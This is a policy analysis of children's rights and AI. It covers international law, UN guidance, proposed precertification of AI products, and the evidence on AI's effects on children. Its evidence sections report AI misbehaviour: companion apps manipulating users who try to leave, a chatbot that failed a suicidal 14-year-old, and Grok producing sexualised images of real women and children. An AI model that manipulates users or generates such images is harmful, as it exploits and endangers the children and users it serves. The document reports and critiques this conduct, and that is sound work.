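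The statement leaves several practical questions open, including who would certify a system, what standard they would use, and how long a certificate would last. Setting a duration is especially hard for chatbots because companies change them so often. A certificate for the version released in March may be of little use in judging the one children are using in June. Requiring fresh approval for every change would slow down safety fixes, but requiring none would let a company certify a cautious chatbot and loosen it afterwards. A workable rule would have to distinguish minor changes from those that need a new test.

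Delay would also keep useful tools from children for longer. The campaigners acknowledge that AI can help children who face barriers because of disability or poverty, and a captioning tool for deaf pupils would have to wait for approval like any other product. Large companies could also afford the tests more easily than small ones. These are good reasons to make the tests lighter for low-risk products, but weaker reasons to let companies release an AI companion for 13-year-olds without independent testing.

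The second demand has a similar rule. Governments would ban manipulative practices, including chatbots that imitate people, "unless and until" businesses could show that they respect children's rights and safety. The same sentence covers AI systems "used to generate child sexual abuse material". The campaigners probably mean ordinary image generators that people have misused, which would stay off the market until their makers had fixed them. Read literally, though, the sentence would let a company seek approval for a system built to generate such material, which the campaigners surely do not intend.

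5Rights says that none of the ten demands creates a new obligation. The statement's footnotes trace most of them to General comment No. 25, the 2021 guidance from the Committee on the Rights of the Child on how the Convention applies in the digital world, and to a joint statement on AI by UN bodies and their partners. For precertification, that claim depends largely on whether those texts require approval or only an assessment. A company that only has to assess its product can find a danger and release it anyway, unless someone else has the power to stop it.

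Guterres's AI Child Safety Pledge comes closer to this demand than the founding declaration does, because one of its three rules concerns safety testing. France expects the coalition's members to take up the pledge, which would bring their commitments closer to the demand. They would still need national laws that let a regulator refuse a product.

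## What does international law already require?

The Convention on the Rights of the Child already bound all 18 of the coalition's member states before they joined. It requires governments to protect children from violence, exploitation and intrusions on their privacy, whether the threat comes from a person or an app. But the treaty dates from 1989 and does not mention AI. Later texts with less legal force give more specific guidance, but none of the main ones requires a company to get approval for an AI product before children use it.

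### The articles that matter most for AI

Article 2 of the Convention requires states to ensure every right in the treaty to each child in their jurisdiction, without discrimination. AI can discriminate without anyone intending it. A reading app that listens to children read aloud might mark a boy with a stammer as a weak reader because its makers trained it mostly on fluent speech. If his school used the score to put him in a lower group, the government would have a duty to act.

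Article 3 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the best interests of the child "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. A ministry choosing a chatbot for schools would therefore have to weigh its effects on pupils as well as its price. Article 21 sets a higher standard for adoption, where best interests must be "the paramount consideration". In most other decisions, a different interest can sometimes prevail, but only after officials have seriously considered what is best for children.

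Under Article 6, states must ensure children's survival and development "to the maximum extent possible". This duty clearly applies to an AI companion that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts. It is harder to apply to a companion that a lonely ten-year-old talks to every afternoon instead of playing with friends, because any effect on the child's development may take years to appear.

Article 16 protects children from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy and gives them a right to legal protection against it. A toy bear that records bedroom conversations, which its maker then uses to train a chatbot, would test whether a country's privacy law is strong enough.

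Articles 13 and 17 protect access to information. A chatbot filter that is too broad can keep useful information from a child, such as an answer to a 15-year-old's question about contraception. Article 17 also encourages guidelines to protect children from harmful material, so governments have to consider both dangers. Any restriction on a child's freedom to seek information must have a basis in law and be necessary for one of the reasons in Article 13, such as protecting health or other people's rights. A government that banned under-16s from all chatbots would have to meet that test.

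Article 28 requires equal opportunity in education, and Article 29 sets the aim of developing each child's abilities "to their fullest potential". An AI tutor could help a village school that has no physics teacher, but a homework agent that writes a pupil's essays might raise her marks without developing her abilities.

Article 19 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child covers physical and mental violence, abuse and neglect, but its wording applies to a child in the care of parents, guardians or "any other person who has the care of the child". A classmate who clones a girl's voice to humiliate her does not fit that description, and neither does a chatbot. Article 34 has no such limit and requires states to protect children from all forms of sexual exploitation and abuse, including exploitative use in pornographic material. An app that turns a schoolgirl's photo into a nude image falls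 within its purpose. Article 34 less clearly covers an image of a child who does not exist, because the drafters were writing about real children. Article 36 adds protection from all other exploitation that harms a child's welfare.

Article 12 adds the right to be heard, which the founding declaration repeats.

### How the treaty reaches governments and companies

Article 4 obliges states to take "all appropriate legislative, administrative, and other measures" to put these rights into practice. For economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, the duty extends only as far as a state's available resources. A poor country can therefore cite a lack of money to justify having no computers in its schools, but not to justify having no privacy law.

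No article of the Convention places a duty directly on a chatbot company. If an app harvests children's voices in a country that has no law against it, the government may be breaching the Convention by failing to protect them, but the company breaks no binding rule there. Companies do have a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding framework from 2011.

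The Committee on the Rights of the Child, made up of 18 independent experts elected by the member states, checks what governments have done. Each state must report within two years of joining the treaty and every five years after that. Under a newer, simplified procedure, the Committee sends its questions first and the state's answers serve as the report, as Leiden Law Blog's *The Committee on the Rights of the Child 101* (2026) explains. Children's organisations and others send their own evidence, and government officials answer questions in Geneva. The Committee then publishes its conclusions, but it cannot compel a state to follow them.

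These reviews have already covered AI. In 2025 the Committee raised the use of Brazilian children's personal data by companies developing AI and welcomed a preliminary ban on this, according to the New Zealand news site Scoop. It also recommended that Norway develop regulations to protect children online, "including in the context of artificial intelligence", according to Norwegian Human Rights Institution's *Children in the digital environment and the right to privacy*. The Committee reviewed Spain in January 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of the Child Closes One Hundredth Session* (2026), six months before Spain launched the coalition.

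The process is slow, and a shortage of UN cash has made it slower. In September, 57 reports were awaiting review and another 59 were overdue, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of the Child Opens One Hundred and First* (2026). The UN had cancelled the Committee's May session, which delayed the reviews of eight states. At eight reviews a session and two sessions a year, the Committee would need more than three years to review the 57 waiting reports, even if no new ones arrived, and by then companies would have replaced most of the chatbots that governments had described in them.

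Children in some countries can also complain directly to the Committee under a separate protocol. It had 53 parties in January 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Closing of session*, and Serbia has since ratified it. At that session the Committee decided 19 complaints and found violations in seven. The complaints dealt with matters such as migration, the age of unaccompanied children and contact with parents, and none involved AI. Children can use this procedure only against a state, so a complaint about a chatbot would have to show that the government had failed to protect the child from it.

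### The United States

The United States helped write the Convention, proposing text or amendments for 38 of its 40 substantive articles, according to Human Rights Watch (2009). Madeleine Albright, then ambassador to the UN, signed it in February 1995. Ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and no president submitted the treaty to the Senate in the next 14 years. The United States has been the only UN member that is not a party to the Convention since Somalia completed its ratification in October 2015 (Human Rights Watch, 2015).

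The Committee therefore cannot review how the American government protects children under the Convention. The United States did ratify the separate protocol on the sale of children, child prostitution and child pornography in 2002, so it has some treaty duties on sexual exploitation.

American companies still have to obey the laws of the countries where they operate. Spain can regulate a Californian company's chatbot if Spanish children use it, and the Convention requires Spain to protect those children. But Spain may struggle to obtain documents or enforce a fine if the company has no office there, and it cannot invoke the Convention to demand help from the US government.

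### What General comment No. 25 adds

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights* covers the digital environment, and its definition of that environment includes AI (paragraph 2). The Committee consulted 709 children in 28 countries for the comment.

Paragraphs 35 to 39 deal with business. States must ensure that companies respect children's rights, and the Committee wants states to do this through laws that they monitor and enforce. These laws should cover any business that affects children, even if its products are not meant for them. They would therefore cover a company that offers an image generator for adults if people used it to make abusive pictures of children.

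Governments should also require companies to carry out and publish child rights impact assessments (paragraph 38). Publication allows a researcher or a rival company to challenge a weak assessment. Paragraph 23 applies a similar duty to governments' own laws, budgets and other decisions about the digital environment.

This comes close to the precertification that 5Rights Foundation and its allies want, but does not require it. For this demand, 5Rights Foundation cites paragraphs on assessments, high standards, and privacy and safety by design, along with paragraphs 15 and 22, which allow for precautionary measures. None of them gives a regulator the job of approving a product before release. The campaigners can still argue that approval is an "appropriate" measure under Article 4 if companies keep releasing products after poor assessments. That is a good reason for states to adopt precertification,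 but it does not show that they already have to.

The Committee is unusually strict about profiling. Paragraph 42 calls for a legal ban on profiling or targeting children of any age for commercial purposes based on a digital record of their real or inferred characteristics. Under such a ban, if a chatbot inferred from a 16-year-old's questions that he was ashamed of his skin, the company could not use that to sell him acne cream. The ban would seem to allow a tutoring app to track his mistakes to choose the next exercise, but it is less clear whether the company could use the same record to sell his parents a more expensive subscription.

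Several paragraphs address manipulative design. Under paragraph 110, states should stop businesses from using highly persuasive or gambling-like features that put commercial interests ahead of the child's. In paragraph 62, the Committee encourages states to prohibit practices that manipulate children's freedom of thought, and adds that automated systems should not "affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions". Taken literally, that would rule out a maths app that praises a child for trying again, or a chatbot that persuades a girl to call a helpline. The Committee presumably meant manipulation, since the paragraph concerns freedom of thought, but a national law would need a narrower definition.

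Paragraphs 43 to 49 cover remedies. Complaint systems should be free, safe, confidential and easy for children to use, and groups of children should be able to bring a case together (paragraph 44). A remedy may include money, an apology, the removal of unlawful content or psychological help, and should come quickly enough to stop further damage (paragraph 46). A company's own complaint form must not prevent a child from going to court or to a regulator (paragraph 48). The same paragraph suggests that states consider protecting children from companies' activities abroad if there is a "reasonable link" between the state and the conduct.

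The Committee has since written General comment No. 27, on children's access to justice and effective remedies. Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission announced the comment's adoption in October in *NHRC welcomes adoption of General Comment No. 27* (2026). More than 5,500 children took part in the drafting, according to UN Geneva.

### How much weight does a general comment carry?

A general comment interprets the Convention but is not itself a treaty, so states do not ratify it. Article 45 of the Convention allows the Committee to make "suggestions and general recommendations", which implies that they are advisory. General comment No. 25 accordingly uses "should" in most places, and uses "obligation" or "duty" mainly where it restates what the Convention already requires.

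The advice is still hard for a government to ignore. Member states created the Committee to monitor the treaty, and it consults widely before adopting its advice. Child Rights Connect's *General Comments* describes how anyone interested can suggest themes, comment on the concept note and submit contributions. The Committee then uses the adopted advice in its reviews, as it did with Norway. A government that rejected the profiling ban would not automatically breach the Convention, but it should expect to explain how else it protects children from commercial exploitation.

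Governments responded in the UN General Assembly's *Rights of the child* (2023), resolution 78/187. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 19 December 2023, according to UN records, so no country, including the United States, asked for one. The resolution is not binding either, but it shows what governments were willing to accept. They only "took note" of General comment No. 25, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a document without endorsing it.

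The governments were also more lenient with companies in places. The Committee wants states to require impact assessments from businesses, while paragraph 39 of the resolution calls on states to encourage these assessments. On manipulation, however, the Assembly used stronger language. It "urges" states to adopt standards that prohibit manipulative practices (paragraph 45), whereas the Committee "encourages" them to do so.

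### What the UN Joint Statement added

ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child*, or the UN Joint Statement, carries the date November 2025, but its signatories launched it in Geneva on 19 January 2026. Thirteen UN and international entities signed it. The Committee, ITU and UNICEF led the work. The other signatories were:

- the International Labour Organization, UNESCO and the UN human rights office
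- the UN's crime research institute and its disarmament office
- the UN special representatives on violence against children and on children in armed conflict
- the UN special rapporteur on the sexual exploitation of children
- the Inter-Parliamentary Union, which brings together national parliaments, and Safe Online

More than 50 organisations added their branding, according to ITU, but no government signed. Four of the six UN bodies in the coalition signed, so they came to Geneva in July with much more detailed recommendations than the founding declaration appears to contain.

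Sophie Kiladze, who chairs the Committee, called the statement the first international "soft-law framework" devoted to children's rights throughout the life of an AI system, UN Geneva reports. Soft law means standards that guide behaviour but do not bind anyone. Much of the statement applies older guidance to AI, though several recommendations go further than General comment No. 25:

- **Emotional attachment:** AI that mimics human interaction must have safeguards in its design to prevent unhealthy attachment by children (4f).
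- **Testing:** Companies should audit their systems regularly, and their checks can include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully (3e).
- **Sexual images:** States should explicitly criminalise offences involving AI-generated or AI-modified child sexual abuse material (4b).
- **Training data:** Children need protection from companies that use their data to train AI without consent (5d).
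- **War and the environment:** Humans must keep control over decisions to use force (4h), and governments and companies should limit AI's environmental harm to children (9b).

The recommendation on emotional attachment fills the clearest gap. In 2021 the Committee worried that devices might replace time with family and friends, but it had no specific rule for machines that act as friends themselves. The signatories did not define "unhealthy", so companies have a lot of room to decide when a safeguard is necessary.

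The newer text is stronger only in parts. It tells companies to get informed consent from parents or caregivers before collecting a child's data (5b), whereas the Committee recognised that an older child may be able to consent alone (paragraph 71). The older guidance may be better for a 17-year-old who wants to ask a chatbot about her sexuality. The newer text also omits the Committee's call for a ban on commercial profiling, but there is no reason to think the signatories meant to withdraw that call, because they recall General comment No. 25 as part of their starting point.

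| Subject | General comment No. 25 | Resolution 78/187 | UN Joint Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company impact assessments | States should require companies to conduct and publish them (38) | States should encourage companies to conduct them (39) | Companies "shall" conduct them regularly (3e) |
| Commercial profiling | States should ban it (42) | Less exposure to marketing (46) | No targeting with harmful or illegal content (4e) |
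| Manipulative design | Encourages a ban (62) | Urges standards that ban it (45) | Safeguards against unhealthy attachment (4f) |
| Remedies | Free, confidential complaints and group cases (44) | Effective remedies and free reporting (38) | Child-friendly justice and effective remedies (1i) |
| Approval before release | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### When protecting a child means reading her messages

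Suppose a messaging app adds a chatbot that reads every private message a 15-year-old girl sends or receives. It looks for signs of self-harm or grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse the child, and alerts the girl's parents if it finds any. The feature could save her life, which Article 6 protects, but it also intrudes on her correspondence, which Article 16 protects, and she may stop writing to a friend she trusts.

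Article 16 prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference, and the Committee explains how to apply those words in paragraph 69. The interference needs a basis in law and a legitimate purpose, should use as little data as possible, and must be proportionate and respect the child's best interests. Preventing abuse is a legitimate purpose, but the company would need a separate justification if it also used the messages to train its next chatbot.

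Necessity depends on whether the scanning works and whether something less intrusive would work as well. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 100,000 conversations involve real danger, and that the chatbot catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would send families 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, or about eleven false alerts for every correct one. A company that reported only the 90 per cent detection rate would make the feature look far better than it is.

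A less intrusive version could scan only messages from adults the girl does not know, do the analysis on her phone, and warn her before anyone else. It would miss abusers she knows, such as an uncle or a football coach. A regulator would need to know how many cases each version catches before deciding that the broader one is necessary.

Proportionality means weighing the expected benefit against the harm to privacy, and much of that harm depends on who receives the alert. General comment No. 25 recognises that a parent may be the threat (para. 77), in which case an automatic message home could endanger the child. It also warns that monitoring may stop a child from contacting a helpline (para. 76). Having a trained person check serious alerts before contacting anyone would reduce both risks. The UN Joint Statement calls human oversight "indispensable" when companies use AI to detect harm (4i).

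The Committee wants decision-makers who assess a child's best interests to look beyond safety and consider all of the child's rights, including access to information and the right to be heard. They should also disclose the criteria they used (paragraph 13). Age matters as well, since a parent has a better case for reading an eight-year-old's messages than a 15-year-old's.

The version that reads everything and automatically alerts parents should fail this test. Under paragraph 75, surveillance should not be routine, indiscriminate or carried out without the child's knowledge, and it should use the least intrusive means available. A narrower version could pass if independent tests showed it caught enough real danger. Reasonable regulators might still disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable, and a parent whose child has been groomed may accept far more than a teenager would.

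The balance changes when the girl types "I want to die" to the chatbot itself. The chatbot has to process her words to reply, so the main privacy question is whether the company tells anyone else. Showing her a helpline number reveals nothing to her parents and should usually come first. If her life appears to be in immediate danger, the company has a much stronger case for contacting the emergency services without her consent.

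## What is AI doing to children, and how good is the evidence?

There is strong evidence that people are using AI to make sexual images of real children. There is less evidence for the other harms that worry the coalition, and much of it comes from studies of adults. Evidence for the claimed benefits is similarly limited. Millions of children use AI for schoolwork, but a large trial in Türkiye found that an ordinary chatbot improved pupils' performance during practice but made them do worse in a later assessment.

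### How many children use AI?

At least 20 million children in ten countries have used AI, according to UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026). The countries are Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Jordan, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia. In each country, UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 and about 1,000 of their parents or caregivers.

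The total includes anyone who had ever used AI, so a child who tried ChatGPT once counts the same as one who uses it every evening. The interviewers gave examples of AI such as ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and the image generator Midjourney. A child who watches recommended videos for hours but has never opened a chatbot would probably have answered no. The survey also left out children under 12 and those who don't use the internet.

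On average, 38 per cent of the children had used AI, ranging from 18 to 50 per cent across countries. Those aged 15 to 17 were more likely to have used it than those aged 12 to 14, and boys and girls used it at similar rates. Only 12 per cent of parents and caregivers had tried it, so many of them would struggle to judge the answers their child got from a chatbot.

European figures are higher than UNICEF's. EU Kids Online (2026), a research network, surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries during 2025 and interviewed 244 teenagers. About seven in ten children had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The survey asked what they had done with it in the past month, a stricter test than whether they had ever tried it. But it took place about a year after UNICEF's survey, which finished in early 2025, so the spread of AI in between probably explains some of the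 gap. In the United States, 64 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds have used a chatbot, according to a Pew Research Center survey that UNICEF cites.

Children mainly use AI for schoolwork. In UNICEF's ten countries, 60 per cent of the children who used AI, about 13 million, had used it for homework. Eleven per cent of users, or about 4 per cent of all the children surveyed, had asked it for advice about something that worried them. In Europe, 15 per cent had used it for advice on health and fitness or to share worries and get support. These shares are small, but even 4 per cent of a country's teenagers can be a lot of people.

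### Sexual images

UNICEF announced in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had "disclosed" that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026) explains that this figure is an estimate based on household surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country, around 11,000 children in all. Researchers multiplied the share who reported a deepfake in each country by the number of children there who use the internet, based on UN population data and estimates of internet use.

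Suppose a country has 5 million children aged 12 to 17, and 80 per cent of them are online. If 20 out of 1,000 surveyed children report a deepfake, the estimate for the country is 2 per cent of 4 million, or 80,000 children. But with only 20 positive answers, the estimate depends heavily on chance, and the true share could easily be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.9 per cent, or about 45,000 to 115,000 children. Adding up 11 countries evens out some of this error, but an error in a very populous country would still affect the total.

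Children's answers may also be wrong. A girl may not know that a classmate has made a fake nude of her, or may not want to tell an interviewer. Another child may mistake a hand-edited picture for an AI deepfake. Children seem more likely to stay silent about this than to exaggerate, so UNICEF's "at least" is reasonable.

In the worst-affected countries the share was one in 25, which UNICEF compares to one child in a typical classroom. That rate does not apply to all 11 countries, and the 11 are not a random sample of the world, so multiplying the total would not give a reliable global figure. The estimate comes from the same project as UNICEF's figures on AI use, whose surveys ended in early 2025, so "the past year" was mostly 2024.

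In the later Grok episode, researchers had the images themselves to examine. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photos of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports estimates that Grok made and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

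The figure for children comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated over 11 days. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group identified 101 sexualised images of children, The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* reports. That is about 0.5 per cent of the sample, which extrapolates to roughly 23,000 of the 4.6 million images.

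Sampling error alone would put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. A bigger uncertainty is whether the group classified the pictures correctly, because neither software nor a human reviewer can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a photo. "Sexualised" is also a broad term, so some of these images may not meet a country's legal definition of child sexual abuse material. The group's total cannot be added to UNICEF's, because the group counted images and UNICEF estimated the number of children, and one girl might appear in fifty pictures.

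A separate analysis, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), reports a higher share of young people in Grok's output, with 2 per cent of more than 20,000 images showing people who appeared to be 18 or younger. But AI Forensics used Google's Gemini model to estimate the ages. The count also included 18-year-olds, who are adults, and was not limited to sexualised images.

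X restricted the feature on 14 January, but Grok's standalone app continued to undress people in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The feature therefore did not disappear as completely as Baerbock suggested in Geneva. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the nonprofit's sample were still accessible.

Specialists who check material one item at a time report much smaller numbers. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). This count excludes everything the charity never saw, including pictures that pupils share in private chats.

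None of these counts measures what happens to a child afterwards, such as whether she changes schools or loses sleep. Governments don't need that evidence to act, because making a sexual image of a real child itself violates her rights. The main uncertainty is how many children this happens to.

### AI companions

About three-quarters of Americans aged 13 to 17 have used an AI companion, according to a survey cited in *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025). The definition is broad enough to include general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT when teenagers use them to role-play or talk about their day. The figure could therefore include both a teenager who once complained to ChatGPT about a teacher and one who talks to the same character on Character.AI every night.

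The survey cannot show what makes a child trust a chatbot, but Kim and colleagues tested one possible cause. They showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose classmates had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot spoke like a friend and promised to be there for her. In the other, it gave similar advice but pointed out that AI has no feelings. Each child read the conversations in random order.

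The children felt emotionally closer to the friendly chatbot, rating it 3.6 out of 5 on average, against 2.8 for the other. They also found it more human-like and trusted it somewhat more. According to the paper's summary, children found both equally helpful, but the average ratings were 4.3 for the friendly version and 3.9 for the other, a larger gap than the one for trust. Making a chatbot more honest about being a machine might therefore make it seem less useful to children.

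This is good evidence that wording affects how children see a chatbot, because the same children judged both versions. But they only read a conversation rather than chatting themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about dependence. The children who preferred the friendly version also had more stress and anxiety and poorer relationships with family and friends. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the friendly style appeals most to the children who could come to rely on it.

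*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations with each app, the user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the reply. Some chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon or implied that they would suffer alone. Others pretended to physically hold the user back.

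Such replies made up 59 per cent of the total on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 27 per cent on Character.AI and 14 per cent on Chai. There were none on the sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation designed for wellbeing. The paper's much-quoted average of 37 per cent excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31. The summary also calls the 1,200 farewells "real", although an AI model wrote the user's side of the conversations. The replies came from the actual apps, so the apps did use these tactics, but the companies may have changed their chatbots since.

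The same researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults with an average age of 42 chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Each person was randomly assigned an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative ones. People who got the ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. The most effective manipulative farewell was one in which the chatbot said it had one more thing to say. People who got it stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper's headline claim that engagement rose "up to 14×" roughly fits the number of messages, but time spent rose only about sixfold.

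The researchers assigned the farewells at random, so they can conclude that the manipulative ones caused people to stay. The hook worked by making people curious, while the pushier tactics made them angry enough to argue. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the people had repeated that they wanted to leave.

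An extra minute and a half is not dependence, however, and the participants were paid adults in their forties who had only just started using the chatbot. The experiment cannot show whether a 13-year-old who has confided in the same character for months would find it much harder to leave, or would have learned to ignore the pleading and close the app. In a further experiment, the tactics made people more inclined to give up the app, so the tactics may not even benefit the companies that use them.

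#### Do companions make users lonelier?

Longer studies better address what worries parents, but their designs are weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who had kept using the chatbot had less contact with other people and lower wellbeing. The study followed the app's users in general, not children specifically.

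A year's gap helps to establish what came first, but not the cause. A student whose friends had drifted away might spend more time with a chatbot and feel worse, even if the chatbot did her no harm. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out by the second survey. If the happiest users had lost interest in both the app and the surveys, the results would look worse than the truth.

Loneliness and chatbot use may well increase each other. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes an analysis of 21 papers that found links in both directions. It also criticises how researchers measure "AI dependence". Many adapt questionnaires about phone or social media addiction, and some of the questions may not distinguish a child who needs a chatbot emotionally from one who needs it to finish an essay.

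Even trials with random assignment can mislead. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) summarises a long experiment in which heavier chatbot users were lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable. But unless researchers also control how much each person uses the chatbot, participants choose this themselves, and those who choose heavy use may have been lonelier to begin with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial with a less alarming result, in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

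Some evidence also points to benefits. The Panel concludes that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as well as talking to a person. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was linked to higher wellbeing, most strongly among the loneliest people. The Character.AI study found a link to lower wellbeing, possibly because it examined continued use over a year. Neither result is much evidence of how companions affect a 12-year-old, who is still learning how to make up with a friend after an argument.

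#### What teenagers report

The most direct evidence about children comes from their own accounts. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts in a Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using the chatbots for fun or comfort. Some then described signs that psychologists associate with addiction, such as needing more time with the chatbot, feeling bad without it, and going back after trying to stop. They tended to stop using it when they noticed the harm, became busier offline or disliked a change to the app.

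*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) found similar themes in a wider analysis of Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers, including damage to schoolwork and social life alongside real emotional support. These studies show that some teenagers feel trapped, but not how many, because teenagers who chat briefly and move on have little reason to post about it. Researchers also have to take users' word for their age.

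The gravest cases involve suicide. The Panel recounts testimony to the US Congress from the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died after an intense, sexualised relationship with a chatbot. He had told the chatbot about his distress, but it didn't direct him to help or alert anyone. Families have taken such cases to court. One conversation can prove that a chatbot failed a child in danger, but it cannot show whether the child would have lived without the chatbot, or how often such failures happen. The Panel also cites studies that found harmful responses in 9 per cent of interactions when people used general-purpose AI for mental health. That rate would be unacceptable for a helpline, although the figure is not specific to children.

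### Learning and thinking

The trial in Türkiye found both a gain and a loss. Researchers randomly divided nearly a thousand secondary school students into three groups, which practised maths without AI, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a tutor that gave hints and led students through the steps. The Panel reports that, compared with no AI, the ordinary chatbot improved performance during practice by 48 per cent and the tutor by 127 per cent.

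Those figures measure how well students did while the AI was helping them. In a later assessment, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The Panel calls this an "illusion of competence". The chatbot may have given students answers they could copy without understanding, so they felt they were making progress until they had to solve a problem alone.

The tutor with hints reduced this loss, which is encouraging but does not mean that it taught students more than ordinary practice would have. The 127 per cent figure is easy to misread as showing that it did, and a company selling an AI tutor would have every reason to quote it. The Panel does not give the size of the later loss, so its most memorable figures are both gains. A ministry that wants to know whether an AI tutor works should ask for the results of a test that pupils took without it, preferably some months later.

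Because the researchers assigned students at random, the trial can show cause and effect, and its participants were the right age. But it covered only maths, in one country. Maths exercises have definite answers that are easy to copy, so a chatbot might affect a history essay or a language lesson differently. Newer models also give better explanations than those available during the trial, but they are better at doing a pupil's homework too.

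The Panel's main conclusion on this subject is more optimistic than that evidence. The Panel says that AI designed for specific tasks is delivering "measurable, evidence-backed gains" in education, science, health and agriculture, though the gains depend on local conditions, including whether teachers are ready to use the technology. But the only school trial it describes in detail is the one in Türkiye.

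Many children use AI in the way that went badly in Türkiye. The Panel cites a survey of European secondary students in which 31 per cent used AI to produce complete solutions. Only 38 per cent of the schools surveyed had set rules for AI, and another 16 per cent had banned it. Some of the teenagers interviewed by EU Kids Online admitted pasting AI answers into their homework. Others limited their use because they feared losing skills, and some wanted teachers to show them how to use AI well.

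Only 8 per cent of high school students in a Mexican survey regularly verified what AI told them, according to UNICEF's *Skills for an AI world*. Pupils who do not know a subject will struggle to spot mistakes, especially when the chatbot sounds certain. Some children in Europe trusted AI more than Wikipedia, which they knew was written by ordinary people.

The long-term effects of AI on how children think are still largely unknown. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a child who was ten then is now about 14, so no study, however careful, could have followed her from primary school to adulthood. UNICEF describes the concern as "cognitive offloading", which means letting AI do the thinking. Children have used calculators for decades without losing the ability to reason, but this is limited reassurance about AI because a calculator cannot plan an argument or decide what a poem means.

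The evidence is thinnest for the youngest children. The Panel worries that AI toys could replace some of the human contact that matters in early childhood and draw children into one-sided attachments, but it gives no measurement of either effect. Studies would have to separate different uses of these toys, since a toddler may lose less by talking to a toy bear while her father cooks than by having the bear replace her bedtime story.

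Children do not share equally in whatever benefits AI brings. EU Kids Online found that some European teenagers switch to English because chatbots work less well in their own language. The Panel reports that the gap in quality between major and neglected languages is not narrowing. This supports Kabogo's warning about African languages, so Kenya may learn little from an English-language trial about how the same tutor would work in Kikuyu.

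### Recommendation systems and harmful content

Children often come across harmful material online, but it is much harder to show that a recommendation system recommended it to them, or how it affected them. EU Kids Online has published the full results of its survey of 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 European countries, conducted between April 2025 and April 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that 30 per cent encountered hate speech at least once a month.

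An algorithm or a friend may have shown them that material. Some children go looking for it, and the Italian newspaper reports that a growing number in Italy do. To measure the algorithm's effect, researchers would need to compare, over time, children who use a personalised feed with similar children who see posts in chronological order, but only the platforms can easily run that experiment.

The Panel says that algorithms designed to hold attention amplify polarising and emotionally charged content. This finding does not establish how much a given child suffers from seeing that content. LSE, the London university that publishes the European survey's results, says they do not support a simple view of social media as "either clearly safe or clearly harmful". López's claim that social media caused a pandemic of mental health problems goes further than this evidence.

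Even less evidence exists about the algorithmic targeting that the coalition's members named as a risk. The Panel warns that AI companions collect sensitive information through intimate conversations, but it does not estimate how often companies use this information to sell things to children.

### How confident is the Scientific Panel?

The Panel does not rate its confidence in its findings on children. Climate scientists who advise the UN label their conclusions with terms such as "high confidence", so ministers can tell a settled finding from a plausible one. Readers of the AI panel's report have to judge how firm each finding is from its wording and sources. The report as a whole reflects a "broad consensus" among the 40 members, none of whom has to endorse every point.

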